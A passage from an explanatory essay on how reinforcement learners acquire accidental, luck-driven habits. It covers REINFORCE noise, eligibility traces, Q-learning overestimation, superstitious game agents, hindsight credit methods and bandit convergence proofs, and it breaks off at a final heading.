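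Luck in the reward is harder to deal with when one reward is used to assign credit to many choices. Suppose an attempt involves 1,001 yes-or-no choices, each made at even odds. Only one affects the outcome, and answering yes rather than no on that choice raises the chance of success from 0.45 to 0.55. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the baseline is 0.5.

Under REINFORCE, the advantage is +0.5 or −0.5, and the gradient for each choice is also +0.5 or −0.5, so each attempt pushes every choice by 0.25 towards yes or no (before multiplying by the step size). An irrelevant choice is equally likely to move towards yes or no. The real choice moves towards yes 55 percent of the time, so its average push is only 0.025, a tenth of the size of each random push. After N attempts, the expected total push on the real choice is 0.025 × N, while the total for an irrelevant choice is typically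 about 0.25 × √N in either direction.

| Attempts | Expected push on the real choice | Typical random push on an irrelevant choice | Irrelevant choices pushed towards yes by more than the expected push on the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 | about 159 |
| 400 | 10 | 5 | about 23 |
| 900 | 22.5 | 7.5 | about 1 |

After 100 attempts, about 159 useless answers have gained more strength than the useful one is expected to gain, and about as many have been pushed equally far towards no. After 900 attempts, roughly one useless answer is still ahead of the useful one's expected gain. These counts come from the normal distribution and assume steps small enough that all the probabilities stay near one half.

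The size of the real effect matters far more than the number of irrelevant choices. If the useful answer raised the success rate by one percentage point instead of ten, the learner would need about 90,000 attempts instead of 900. With a million irrelevant choices instead of a thousand, it would need about 2,300 attempts before only one of them remained ahead.

With more attempts, the real choice stands out more, but the effects of the random pushes also accumulate. In the example, a learner with a step size of 0.01 takes around 108,000 attempts to give the useful answer 99 percent of the time, if the baseline follows the average reward. By then a typical irrelevant choice has drifted from even odds to about 69 or 31 percent yes. A step ten times smaller needs ten times as many attempts and leaves a typical irrelevant choice at about 56 or 44 percent. So the learner can solve its task almost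 perfectly and still finish training with hundreds of small, arbitrary preferences.

### Credit by recency

An eligibility trace replaces this even spread of credit with one that favours recent actions. The learner keeps a weight for each past action, and the weight fades by a fixed factor at every step. When things turn out better or worse than the learner had predicted, it credits or blames each past action in proportion to its current weight. An action from k steps earlier has the weight

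(γλ)^k

Here γ, a number just below 1, sets the strength of discounting, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much faster the trace fades than it would from discounting alone.

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the weight on a past action falls to 0.891 of its value at each step. An action from ten steps back has a weight of 0.32, and one from fifty steps back has 0.003. If the action that earned the reward came twenty steps earlier, its weight is about 0.1, and an irrelevant action taken just before the reward gets about ten times as much credit. Skinner's explanation assigns credit in much the same way, by closeness in time to the reward.

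The average credit to an irrelevant action is still zero, and the trace changes only the size of the updates. It nearly eliminates random updates to actions taken long before the reward, but it also weakens the signal for early actions that did cause the reward. At λ = 0, the learner directly credits only the latest action. Earlier actions receive credit over later attempts, as the learner's predictions improve and information about the reward moves back one step at a time.

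### The best of several noisy estimates

Noise can also shape behaviour through those predictions. In value-based learning, the learner estimates each action's value, meaning how much return it will bring, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Watkins introduced the best-known version, Q-learning, in 1989. It moves the estimate for an action towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action.

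The problem arises because Q-learning uses the highest estimated value among the available actions. Suppose ten actions are all worthless, and their estimated values have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is usually too high. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest estimate averages about 1.54, compared with 0.56 for two actions and 2.5 for a hundred. Q-learning then passes this overestimate back to the preceding action.

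Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this as a main reason why Q-learning often failed when people combined it with neural networks and similar methods. A network estimates values for situations that it has not met by generalising from those it has, which leaves some error in every estimate. They assumed errors spread evenly between −ε and +ε, and for n equally good actions they derived an average overestimate of

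ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

before discounting, or 0.82ε for ten actions. If one action is clearly best, so that its range of error does not overlap with the others, the overestimate disappears. They therefore expected the problem to be worse in navigation, where many small movements are about equally good, than in games, where good moves are few.

The errors also build up along a path. Thrun and Schwartz considered a task that pays 1 on reaching a goal and nothing before. The learner can find the goal only if estimated values rise with each step towards it, and discounting makes them rise because distant rewards are worth less. If every update overestimates by an amount c, the values stop rising once the discount factor γ exceeds 1/(1 + c). With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, that threshold is about 0.94. Under slightly different assumptions, a learner with five actions and sixty steps to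 the goal should fail unless the errors stay below about 0.009.

They tested this with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal around an obstacle, with a reward of +1 for arriving and −1 for a collision. The best method stored past experiences and interpolated between them, and even it failed completely at γ = 0.98. One type of neural network often produced values 10 or more above the correct ones, although the robot could never earn more than 1. These results agree with the analysis only in broad terms, because the bounds describe worst cases and the robot had five actions in one simple environment.

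Unlike drift, overestimation has a consistent direction, even though the underlying errors average zero. It does no harm if it raises the value of every action equally, since their ranking stays the same. But suppose one door leads to a room with ten worthless actions and another to a room with a single action that the learner correctly values at 1. With the errors above, the first room looks worth 1.54 on average, so the learner will often go there. This harmful habit comes from noise alone and can last as long as the estimates stay noisy. Thrun and Schwartz expected it to fade for methods with unlimited memory, whose errors shrink with more data, and to persist for networks of fixed size. They also recommended eligibility traces, which make updates rely more on rewards the learner actually received and less on its own inflated estimates.

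van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, later proposed keeping two separate sets of estimates, using one to pick the best action and the other to say how much it is worth. In the example of the ten worthless actions, the second set has no reason to be lucky about the same action, so its estimate averages zero. This method sometimes underestimates instead. The problem has not gone away, and *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in many reinforcement learning algorithms.

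### Why bad luck outlasts good luck

Experience can correct an overrated action as long as the learner tries it. Suppose a learner can choose between a safe option, which always gives 0, and a risky one whose results vary with a standard deviation of 1. It tries the risky option once, then always takes whichever option has the better average so far. If the risky option averages −1, about one learner in six has a lucky first try and chooses it again. Further tries then bring its average down, and the learner switches to the safe option. If the risky option averages +1, about one learner in six has a bad first try and returns to the safe option. That learner never tries the risky option again, so it never discovers its mistake and misses out on an average of 1 per trial.

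Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described how a learner that repeats what went well and avoids what went badly will end up avoiding options with variable results, even if it has no dislike of risk, because these options produce more bad first impressions. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either. They offered it as an explanation of why people and organisations seem averse to risk and resistant to change.

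Their argument assumed that a bad impression leads to complete avoidance. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that sampling the option less is enough to bias the learner's estimate. In his example, an option's results have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. Its final estimate is the average of all the results. Across many learners, these estimates average −0.141 instead of 0, and 58.7 percent of them are negative.

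The bias arises because later results dilute a bad start much less than a good one, although both are equally common. A learner whose first two results averaged +1 adds ten more, which average 0, so it can expect to finish at 2/12, or about 0.17. A learner whose first two averaged −1 adds only one more and can expect to finish at −2/3. The bias is stronger when results vary more. Denrell adds that it disappears as samples accumulate, which they do if the learner never completely stops trying the option. An accidental avoidance then wears off, but slowly, because the learner gathers the least evidence about the options it has misjudged.

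The effect does not disappear entirely in Bayesian learners, which Denrell also considered. These learners start with correct expectations about how good options tend to be and weigh each new result properly, allowing for how few they have seen. Their beliefs are right on average. Yet when options and results both follow normal distributions, and the learners sample more after a good start, more than half finish with a belief below the average, balanced by a minority that finish further above it. Denrell points out that cutting back early is often sensible, since continuing to test an option that looks much worse than the others means passing up options that look better. A learner can therefore keep avoiding an option because of early bad luck, even if it weighed its results correctly.

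## False credit in deep networks and attempts to remove it, 2018 to 2026

The learners in the previous section adjusted a handful of numbers, whereas a deep network adjusts millions and often has to choose its actions from a screen image. Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) reported in *"Superstition" in the Network* that game-playing agents of this kind seemed to learn superstitions like those of Skinner's pigeons.

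The experiments used A2C (advantage actor-critic), a relative of REINFORCE in which a critic estimates the expected return from each situation, and that estimate serves as the baseline. They covered four small video games in which the easiest rewards lead away from the best strategy. Each game had five agents, trained from different random starts for five million frames each.

Three of the games produced failures that had little to do with accidental credit. In DeceptiCoins, taking a nearby path with a few coins closes off a distant path with more, and the agents took the nearby path on the largest level. In Flower, seeds grow into flowers worth up to 10 points, and the agents' scores fell as they became quicker at picking the flowers young. In WaferThinMints, each of the first nine mints adds a point, but the tenth ends the game and subtracts 20. The agents scored worse in that game than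 all six planning programs that Bontrager and colleagues ran for comparison. In each case the agents' actions earned the rewards they received, but the agents explored too little or failed to learn that the value of an action had changed.

### Running to the corner

The paper's title comes from the fourth game, Invest. The agent collects a few coins and can then invest points by walking onto one of three bankers, who disappears and later returns with a profit. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 ticks of the game clock. The red banker turns 7 into 15 after 60 ticks, and the blue one turns 5 into 10 after 90.

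At first the agents bumped into all three bankers by chance and scored fairly well. But investing reduces the score at once and raises it only much later, so they learned to avoid the blue banker, then the red one and finally the green one. Later they rediscovered the green banker, and all five agents settled on the same routine. They invested, ran to the far right of the board, waited in a corner until the banker returned, and then ran back to invest again. Some always used the top corner and others the bottom one. The routine wasted time, because an agent waiting next to the banker could reinvest sooner. If the run back took ten ticks, each cycle would last 40 ticks instead of 30, and the agent would miss a quarter of its possible investments.

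Bontrager and colleagues assumed that the agents had happened to wander off after investing, and that the payout had then reinforced being in that spot. The training settings make this plausible. Each update counted actual rewards over only five steps and relied on the critic for anything later. The direct credit for the payout therefore went to the last few moves, which had taken the agent to the corner or kept it there, and not to the investment that had earned it 30 ticks earlier.

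They also noticed that the time needed to reach the corner roughly matched the banker's delay, which suggests another explanation. The screen looks much the same throughout the wait if the agent stands still, but if it walks, its position shows how much time has passed. The walk may therefore have helped the critic predict the payout, and so helped the agent learn to invest at all. In that case the walk contributed to the reward during training, even though it wasted time in each game.

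The choice of corner varied between runs, as accidental credit would predict. But all five agents ran to the far side, and the pigeon experiments showed that a ritual shared by every learner is weak evidence of accident. Bontrager and colleagues did not test whether the walk was an accident or a way of timing the delay. Retraining with a longer delay might distinguish the two, since agents using the walk as a clock should choose a longer route. The routine did last until the end of training, although most agents in early tests had settled on a strategy within two million frames.

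### How credit spreads through shared weights

As with Williams's unit, an update made in one situation also changes behaviour in others that share its weights. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, express this for a network that estimates values. After an update in situation s, the estimate in another situation s′ changes by approximately

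α × K(s′, s) × error in s

The error is the gap between the learner's target and its estimate. K measures how far the two situations depend on the same weights in the same way. It is the dot product of the two gradients, found by multiplying them weight by weight and adding the results. If the two situations have no weights in common, K is zero and no credit spreads between them.

Parameter sharing can also turn drift into a mannerism of the whole model. Suppose a stock phrase has a separate parameter in each of a thousand situations. After enough random updates, the phrase may open 73 percent of answers in some situations and 27 percent in others, but these differences roughly cancel and its overall frequency hardly changes. If all the situations depend on one shared parameter, a lucky answer in any of them makes the phrase more likely in all of them, so its overall frequency drifts too.

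Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often a single update changes which action an agent estimates to be best. They studied two agents that learn action values from Atari games, DoubleDQN (a deep version of double Q-learning) and the larger R2D2. On average, each update changed the preferred action in about 9 percent of states for DoubleDQN, which learns from only 32 game moves at a time, and about 6 percent for R2D2. Over ten million updates, an agent that changes at about this rate switches its preferred action about a million times in each state. More than 50 practitioners estimated how many updates it would take to change the action in 10 percent of states, and their median answer was 1,000, when the correct answer was one.

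The switching continued at about 5 percent per update late in training, when scores had stopped improving. It stayed high when Schaul and colleagues trained on a fixed set of data or used actual returns as the learning targets. It dropped sharply only when they replaced the deep network with a linear one. They concluded that this churn needs both noisy updates and a network in which every update can affect every state.

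These figures suggest that an accidental preference in a value-based agent is usually short-lived, though they don't measure accidental credit, because churn includes useful corrections and swaps between equally good actions. If the switching were spread evenly over states, a preference would last 10 to 20 updates on average. Churn also seems to protect against lock-in. The Atari agents often learned well without deliberate random actions, because their preferences kept changing. When Schaul and colleagues removed the random actions and made the agents act on an older, rarely updated copy of the network, performance collapsed in most games.

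These 2022 results come from agents that always prefer the action with the highest estimate. A policy that outputs probabilities may change more smoothly. Tang and Berseth extended the analysis to policy-based methods and argued that changes in the value estimates and in the policy amplify each other. Their method, CHAIN, penalises changes in the network's outputs on a second batch of data while the network trains on the first. It reduced churn and improved learning in small Atari-like games and simulated robot control, and it helped more with wider or deeper networks. However, it needs extra computation at every update and limits helpful as well as harmful spread. It also does not correct false credit in the situation where the reward arrived.

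### Asking whether the reward would have come anyway

Another approach is to work out which actions affected a reward and credit only those. For example, a learner first picks up a key or leaves it, with equal probability. It then passes a slot machine that gives a reward of +3 or −3 at random, regardless of what the learner has done. Finally, it reaches a door, where it collects a treasure worth 1 if it has the key.

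With a baseline of 0, REINFORCE pushes the parameter for picking up the key by half the return if the learner took the key, and by minus half the return if it did not. A learner that takes the key and loses 3 at the slot machine gets a return of −2, so the update makes taking the key less likely. The average push is +0.25, which is correct, but most of each push comes from the slot machine.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, proposed a second model that looks backwards. Given that the learner reached state y, it estimates the probability h that the learner had chosen action a in the earlier state s. The method then weights each later reward by

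h(a | s, y) / π(a | s) − 1

If the action had no influence on reaching y, knowing that y happened gives no information about whether the learner took that action, so h equals π, the weight is zero, and the reward contributes nothing. If the action made y more likely, the weight is positive. The weights also apply to actions that the learner did not take, so it can learn about all of them from one attempt.

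This does not help in the example, because the state after the slot machine includes whether the learner is carrying the key. Given a state with the key in hand, the model assigns probability 1 to the learner having picked it up, so h is 1 and the weight for picking it up is 1/0.5 − 1 = +1. The weight for leaving the key behind is −1. Together, these weights credit the slot machine's payout to picking up the key, exactly as REINFORCE does.

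Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, call these spurious contributions. They proved that hindsight credit by state is the same as REINFORCE, apart from some details of the formula, whenever each sequence of actions leads to its own distinct state. Screen images come close to meeting this condition, since almost any action changes the picture. Their method, COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis), assigns hindsight credit by reward instead. A payout of +3 is equally likely with or without the key, so its weight is zero. Only a learner with the key can collect the treasure, so the treasure has a weight of +1 for taking the key and −1 for leaving it.

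| What happened | Push from REINFORCE | Push when crediting by state | Push when crediting by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key taken, slot machine pays +3 | +2 | +2 | +0.5 |
| Key taken, slot machine pays −3 | −1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Key left, slot machine pays +3 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Key left, slot machine pays −3 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Average | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

All three methods are right on average, but the variance of the pushes is 37 times smaller when the learner credits by reward. The learner therefore needs about 37 times fewer attempts to estimate the average push equally well. If the key did nothing, the treasure would be just as likely without it. Every push would then be zero and a neutral habit would not drift, provided that the backward-looking model is accurate.

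Harutyunyan and colleagues tested their method on three tiny problems, with 100 runs each. In one, an early choice determines a final reward, and random rewards come in between. Crediting by state handled that noise better than the alternatives. But the states in between look the same whichever choice the learner made, so they don't contain the information that causes trouble in the key example.

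Meulemans and colleagues tested COCOA on a task like the key example, with 100 steps between key and door and randomly valued apples along the way. With exact weights, COCOA learned to fetch the treasure almost immediately, while crediting by state did barely better than REINFORCE. COCOA still beat the other methods when neural networks learned the weights. The tasks were small, though, with few possible actions, and the main test used a one-dimensional track.

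COCOA also has trouble telling apart rewards of the same size. If the slot machine paid +1 or −1, a win there would look the same as the treasure. A learner that left the key behind and won 1 would then receive a push of +0.25 towards picking it up. The average over many attempts remains correct, but luck again affects individual updates to some extent. Meulemans and colleagues therefore built a version that assigns credit using learned features of the rewarding object, and it handled equal rewards well.

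The backward-looking model is a larger difficulty. The correct value of h depends on the current policy, so the model has to keep learning as the policy changes, mostly from recent data. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* identified learning the model from limited data as an open problem. Unlike random credit, an inaccurate model also changes the average push. If it consistently and wrongly links a habit to a reward, more training strengthens the habit, much as a systematic reward error would.

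### Rewards that arrive at once

COCOA still uses REINFORCE for the reward that comes immediately after an action. Suppose the learner in the example also chooses whether to pass the slot machine on the left or the right, and the machine pays in the same step. The side doesn't affect the payout, but COCOA still gives the choice a push of 1.5 in one direction or the other.

*Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the learner decides at the first of 50 steps whether to take an umbrella. No later action has any effect, and every step except the last brings a random reward. COCOA learned far more slowly than R-HCA, the paper's corrected version, although both had an exact backward-looking model. R-HCA applies the same weighting to immediate rewards, so the payout at the slot machine would no longer push the learner towards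 either side. In a choice between two actions with very noisy rewards, this change cut the variance of the updates from 5.99 to 0.11.

The correction does not always help. Ramesh and colleagues varied the noise and the delay in a game of catching falling fruit. R-HCA did best when the noise was high and the actions that mattered came long before the outcome. With little noise, an ordinary actor-critic method was best at nearly every delay. On Lunar Lander, a standard spacecraft-landing task with frequent and informative rewards, all the hindsight methods did far worse than actor-critic. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the reward in this task combines too many factors for the model to tell which action caused it. Their tests also used small problems.

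In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) use a language model to assign credit instead of training a backward-looking model. They give the language model the record of an attempt, ask which earlier events explain the reward, and move the reward to those events, keeping its total the same. In the survival game Crafter, with all rewards held back until the end, this method learned well, while the standard method PPO (proximal policy optimisation) did little better than random play. The new method also did well in a word-combining game and in tests on recommendation systems. The language model has knowledge that a new learner lacks, such as that tools require materials. But it could give the same plausible wrong explanation in every attempt, and averaging would not remove that error.

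### When one rare failure dominates an update

Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, considers a different source of noise, the rare action that fails. Suppose a policy chooses among 100 answers, giving the right one 90 percent of the time and each of the 99 wrong ones equally often. The reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, with a baseline of 0.5. A right answer raises its own score by only 0.05, because that answer is already likely. A wrong answer raises the right one's score by 0.45, which is useful, but also lowers its own by 0.5. The policy gives that particular wrong answer only about once in a thousand attempts, so much of the update changes a score that hardly matters.

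Chance determined which of the 99 wrong answers came up, but the blame is deserved, so this is not accidental credit in the strict sense. In a network with shared weights, the large push can also affect other situations.

Osband multiplies each update by a factor between 0 and 1,

sigmoid(advantage × surprisal)

where surprisal is the negative logarithm of the action's probability, so rare actions have a high surprisal. In the example, the factor is about 0.03 for a wrong answer and 0.51 for a right one. A rare action that succeeded would get 0.97. The direction of a typical batch update is then much closer to the true gradient, with only about 1 percent of the original misalignment remaining. For a policy that is right half the time, 4 percent remains.

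The factor also changes the average update, however much data the learner has. Osband considers this an advantage when a policy faces many problems at once. With a baseline of 0, an ordinary policy gradient gives nearly twice as much weight to a problem the policy solves 99 percent of the time as to one it solves half the time. The factor reduces this ratio to about one and a half, so the harder problem gets a larger share of each update.

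The method beat REINFORCE and PPO at recognising handwritten digits from right-or-wrong feedback alone, and at training small transformers to reverse a sequence. Across 28 simulated control tasks, it was never the worst of the methods compared. Osband leaves open whether the method works in large-scale transformer training.

When rewards are random, the change in the average also pushes the policy toward whichever option is rarer. Suppose the stock phrase from the first section, which has no effect on reward, now opens 90 percent of answers, and the advantage is +1 or −1 at random. An answer without the phrase is rare, so its factor is 0.91 if it is lucky and 0.09 if it is unlucky. Leaving the phrase out therefore gains much more from good luck than it loses from bad luck. With a step size of 0.1, θ changes by an average of about −0.0035 per update, compared with zero under REINFORCE. If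 the phrase opened only 10 percent of answers, the average change would be equally large in the other direction.

In this simple case, random variation in the reward makes the method push the policy steadily towards even odds, which would gradually undo a useful habit as well as an accidental one. Even if the phrase raised the reward by a tenth of a unit, the average update would still make the phrase less likely when the policy used it 90 percent of the time. Osband shows that the method leaves an optimal policy unchanged because the advantages there are zero, but a sampled advantage that includes a coin toss is never zero. The digit test could not reveal this problem because its reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

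## Whether chance habits wash out: convergence results since 2020

Linear reward-inaction can lock a learner into the worse of two actions permanently. Most modern policies instead use the softmax, which gives each action a score, called a logit, and picks the action with a probability proportional to e raised to its logit. With two actions this is the sigmoid from the stock-phrase example, where θ is the difference between the two logits. No finite logit gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so a softmax learner never reaches a point it cannot leave. But the probability of one action can get so close to 1 that the learner stops trying the other in practice, and before 2023 nobody had proved that plain REINFORCE with a fixed step size would always recover.

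### Updates that commit too quickly

The standard theory of noisy gradient methods uses the variance of the updates and the curvature of the objective (how sharply expected reward bends as the parameters change) to predict how learning will go. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that these two quantities are not enough to predict learning in bandits. They mainly studied the natural policy gradient, a variant of REINFORCE that, with a softmax policy, divides each update by the probability of the chosen action.

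In their simplest example, the better of two actions always pays 1, the worse always pays 0, and the baseline is −1. Both payoffs are above the baseline, so the learner strengthens whatever it picks. If p is the probability of the better action, picking it raises θ by 2α/p, and picking the worse one lowers θ by α/(1 − p). The average change is

p × 2α/p − (1 − p) × α/(1 − p) = +α

So the average update favours the better action by the same amount at every p. Yet when Chung and colleagues ran the learner 100 times for 200 steps, the share of runs that ended on the worse action rose from 5 to 14 to 22 percent as the step size increased.

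A typical run differs from the average. Each time the learner picks the worse action, θ falls by at least α, so p soon shrinks exponentially and the learner may never pick the better action again. If it did, the update would be huge, because 2α/p grows as p shrinks. These rare updates keep the average right, but an unlucky run never gets one.

The low baseline acts like an extra reward of 1 for every action, so this is accidental credit even though the payoffs are not random. As in the earlier case with payoffs of 1 and 0.5, a baseline between the two payoffs removes the problem. With the minimum-variance baseline, 1 − p, every update is +α.

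To separate the effect of variance from the effect of the baseline, Chung and colleagues compared baselines equally far above and below 1 − p, which give updates with equal variance. If they lowered the baseline by more than 1, the learner could settle permanently on the worse action. If they raised it by that much, θ was still certain to pass any given level at some point. In a bandit with payoffs of 1, 0.7 and 0, even the baseline with the least variance could fail, because it sometimes fell below 0.7 and so strengthened the second-best action. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 had more variance but always led to the best action.

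### How fast a method can safely commit

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this into a general test. If a learner happens to pick the same action on every trial, the combined probability of its other actions shrinks. If it shrinks like 1/t^κ after t trials, the exponent κ is the method's committal rate for that action. They proved that a method is guaranteed to find the best action only if κ is at most 1 for every worse action.

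The condition comes from multiplying probabilities. If the other actions have a combined probability of 1/t on trial t, the chance that the learner avoids them all from trial 2 to trial T is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (T − 1)/T = 1/T

which falls to zero, so the learner is bound to try something else sooner or later. If their combined probability is 1/t² instead, the chance of avoiding them never drops below one half.

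With positive rewards and no baseline, the natural gradient raises the logit of a repeated action by at least a fixed amount each time. The probability of the other actions therefore shrinks exponentially, so the committal rate κ is infinite. The plain softmax gradient raises the logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the repeated action, so its updates shrink as p approaches 1. Its committal rate is exactly 1, the highest that the condition allows.

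Mei and colleagues also proved a trade-off between speed and reliability. Unless a method has outside information that distinguishes the best action from the others, it either finds the best action with certainty, but no faster than a rate of 1/t, or converges faster but sometimes never finds it. PPO and similar methods derive from the natural gradient, and the 2021 paper uses this trade-off to explain why their results vary so much between random seeds. It recommends running several copies and keeping the best. If each copy failed 22 percent of the time, five copies would all fail about once in 2,000 attempts. This does not remove neutral habits, because selecting by reward cannot distinguish between copies that differ only in a neutral habit.

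These results hold for batches of any fixed size but assume rewards without noise. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that subtracting the policy's current expected reward as a baseline also makes the natural gradient converge to a best policy, at a rate of 1/t. The variance of the updates remains unbounded, and the paper attributes the convergence to the baseline making them less aggressive.

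### Why the plain softmax gradient recovers

A committal rate of 1 means that the softmax gradient can recover, but does not guarantee that it will. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with noisy rewards, the learner settles on the best action with probability 1. Its expected shortfall in reward after t trials is at most C/t, where the constant C depends on the problem and the starting policy. Both results assume a finite number of actions, bounded rewards, a small fixed step size and no two actions with the same average reward.

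The factor that slows softmax learning near certainty also shrinks the noise there. With a small enough step, average progress always outweighs the harm from noise, so expected reward rises on average and the policy approaches certainty on some action. Suppose this is not the best action. Every better action then has a higher expected reward than the policy's average, so its logit rises on average. Mei and colleagues show that the logits of the better actions cannot fall without limit and that the logit of the favoured action cannot rise without limit. The favoured action's probability therefore cannot approach 1, which contradicts the assumption.

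*Small steps no more* (2025), by Mei and several of the same co-authors, extends the result to a fixed step of any size. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the learner picks only action A from some point on. The probabilities of the other actions must then add up to a finite total over all remaining trials. Each update changes A's logit in proportion to the combined probability of the others, so A's logit can rise only by a finite amount. The other actions therefore keep some minimum probability, which makes their total infinite. This contradicts the assumption, so the learner keeps picking at least two actions forever.

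The worst of the actions that the learner never abandons has a lower expected reward than the policy's average, so its logit falls without limit. The same then happens to the next worst, and so on until only the best is left. A separate proof by contradiction shows that the learner never abandons the best action. Once the best action has become likely, which happens at some unknown time, the average shortfall over the next T trials shrinks in proportion to ln(T)/T.

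The theorem applies directly to a habit that lowers average reward if the learner faces the same choice repeatedly. The learner will eventually drop the habit, however often it has been rewarded by chance.

### How long a costly habit survives

The theorems do not give a date, but we can estimate one for a policy with a single habit. Let p be the probability of the habit, c its cost in expected reward, and σ the standard deviation of the advantage. From the formula for the average update in the first section, the logit falls on average by

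α × c × p × (1 − p)

per sample. The random part of each update has a typical size of α × σ × √(p(1 − p)). As before, the total push grows in proportion to N and the noise in proportion to √N, so the two are equal when

N = σ² / (c² × p × (1 − p))

The step size cancels because it scales the push and the noise equally. If p stays roughly constant and σ = 1, the push exceeds the noise after the following numbers of samples.

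| How often the policy shows the habit | Habit costs 0.1 | Habit costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 400 | 40,000 |
| 90 percent | about 1,100 | about 111,000 |
| 99 percent | about 10,000 | about 1 million |
| 99.9 percent | about 100,000 | about 10 million |

A habit that costs a tenth as much takes a hundred times as many samples to show up as costly.

Once the push dominates, how fast the habit shrinks depends on the step size. If we ignore the noise, reducing the probability of a habit that lowers reward by 0.1 from 99 to 50 percent takes about 10,800 samples at a step size of 0.1, or 108,000 at 0.01. Almost nine tenths of those samples are needed to get from 99 to 90 percent.

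Noise can make the wait much longer. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, treats the logit as a continuous random process, an approximation that he believes to be good but has not proved. For two actions, the average push and the variance of the noise both contain the factor p(1 − p), so their ratio is the same at every p. It follows that noise will at some point raise a costly habit's logit by x above its starting level with probability

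e^(−2cx / (ασ²))

For a habit's probability to go from 50 to 99 percent, its log-odds must rise by 4.6. With σ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, this happens in about one in 10,000 runs for a habit that lowers average reward by 0.1, and in 40 percent of runs for one that lowers it by 0.01. A habit that doesn't lower average reward would always reach 99 percent eventually. At a step size of 0.01, the chance for the habit that lowers average reward by 0.01 also falls to about one in 10,000.

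By the same approximation, a habit that earns 0.1 less reward than the alternative takes an average of about 20,600 samples to fall from 99 to 50 percent at a step size of 0.1, roughly double the figure without noise. Once the step size reaches 2c/σ², the average wait becomes infinite. Every run still falls to 50 percent eventually, but a few first drift so close to certainty that their long waits make the average infinite. This is consistent with *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), which found a sharp step-size threshold for bandits with two actions, proportional to the difference in their average rewards. Total lost reward grows only logarithmically with the number of trials below the threshold, but can grow much faster above it, as a power of the number of trials.

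### Habits that cost nothing

With c = 0 the estimate of N is infinite, because there is no push to overtake the noise. The convergence proofs do not show that a neutral habit washes out either. Both papers by Mei and his co-authors assume that no two actions have the same average reward, and a neutral habit is such a tie. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), which also works in continuous time, allows ties among the worse actions but requires a single best one. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, allows ties for the best action, but his theorem limits only the reward that the learner loses. A learner loses nothing whether it splits its choices evenly between two tied best actions or always picks the same one.

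If the stock phrase has its own parameter, its probability drifts. Starting from 50 percent, with σ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the probability takes about 24,000 updates on average to reach either 99 percent or 1 percent, and either is equally likely. At a step size of 0.01, it takes about 2.4 million. Unlike a habit under linear reward-inaction, this one never becomes strictly permanent, but the steps are smallest near the extremes, so a policy that trains for long enough spends nearly all its time close to one of them.

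Neutral habits can also be self-reinforcing while the learner is still improving at its task, as Mei and colleagues remark in their 2023 paper. Suppose a softmax policy chooses among three answers: a right answer with the stock phrase (30 percent), the same answer without it (20 percent) and a wrong answer (50 percent). Right answers earn a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The average update to each logit is the step size times the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. The logit for the right answer with the phrase therefore rises by 0.15 times the step size on average, and the logit for the one without it by 0.10 times, though both answers earn the same reward.

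The lead keeps growing as long as the policy still gives wrong answers. If we follow the average updates until the policy gives the wrong answer only 1 percent of the time, the share of right answers that include the phrase rises from 60 to about 83 percent. This happens even without noise, because rewarding right answers that contain the phrase also strengthens the phrase. It would not happen if the phrase had its own parameter and did not affect correctness, as in the first section. The strength of the effect in a real network therefore depends on whether the network learns the phrase together with the answer or separately.

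Lattimore found that noise and this self-reinforcement together can make a policy favour an action that earns less on average. In his example, the two best actions are nearly equal and all the others are much worse. The bad actions quickly lose probability to the two good ones, but noise gives one of the two an early lead, which self-reinforcement then widens. By the time the bad actions are negligible, the policy has in effect picked one of the two at random and gives it nearly all the probability. If it picked the worse one, it then behaves like a learner with two actions that starts with very little probability on the better one.

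Avoiding this requires a step size no larger than about the square of the difference between the two best actions' average rewards. Lattimore's simulations used a difference of 0.002, which limits the step size to about four millionths. His proof applies only when there are more than a handful of bad actions, and he believes a single one would not be enough.

### "Eventually" against a finite training run

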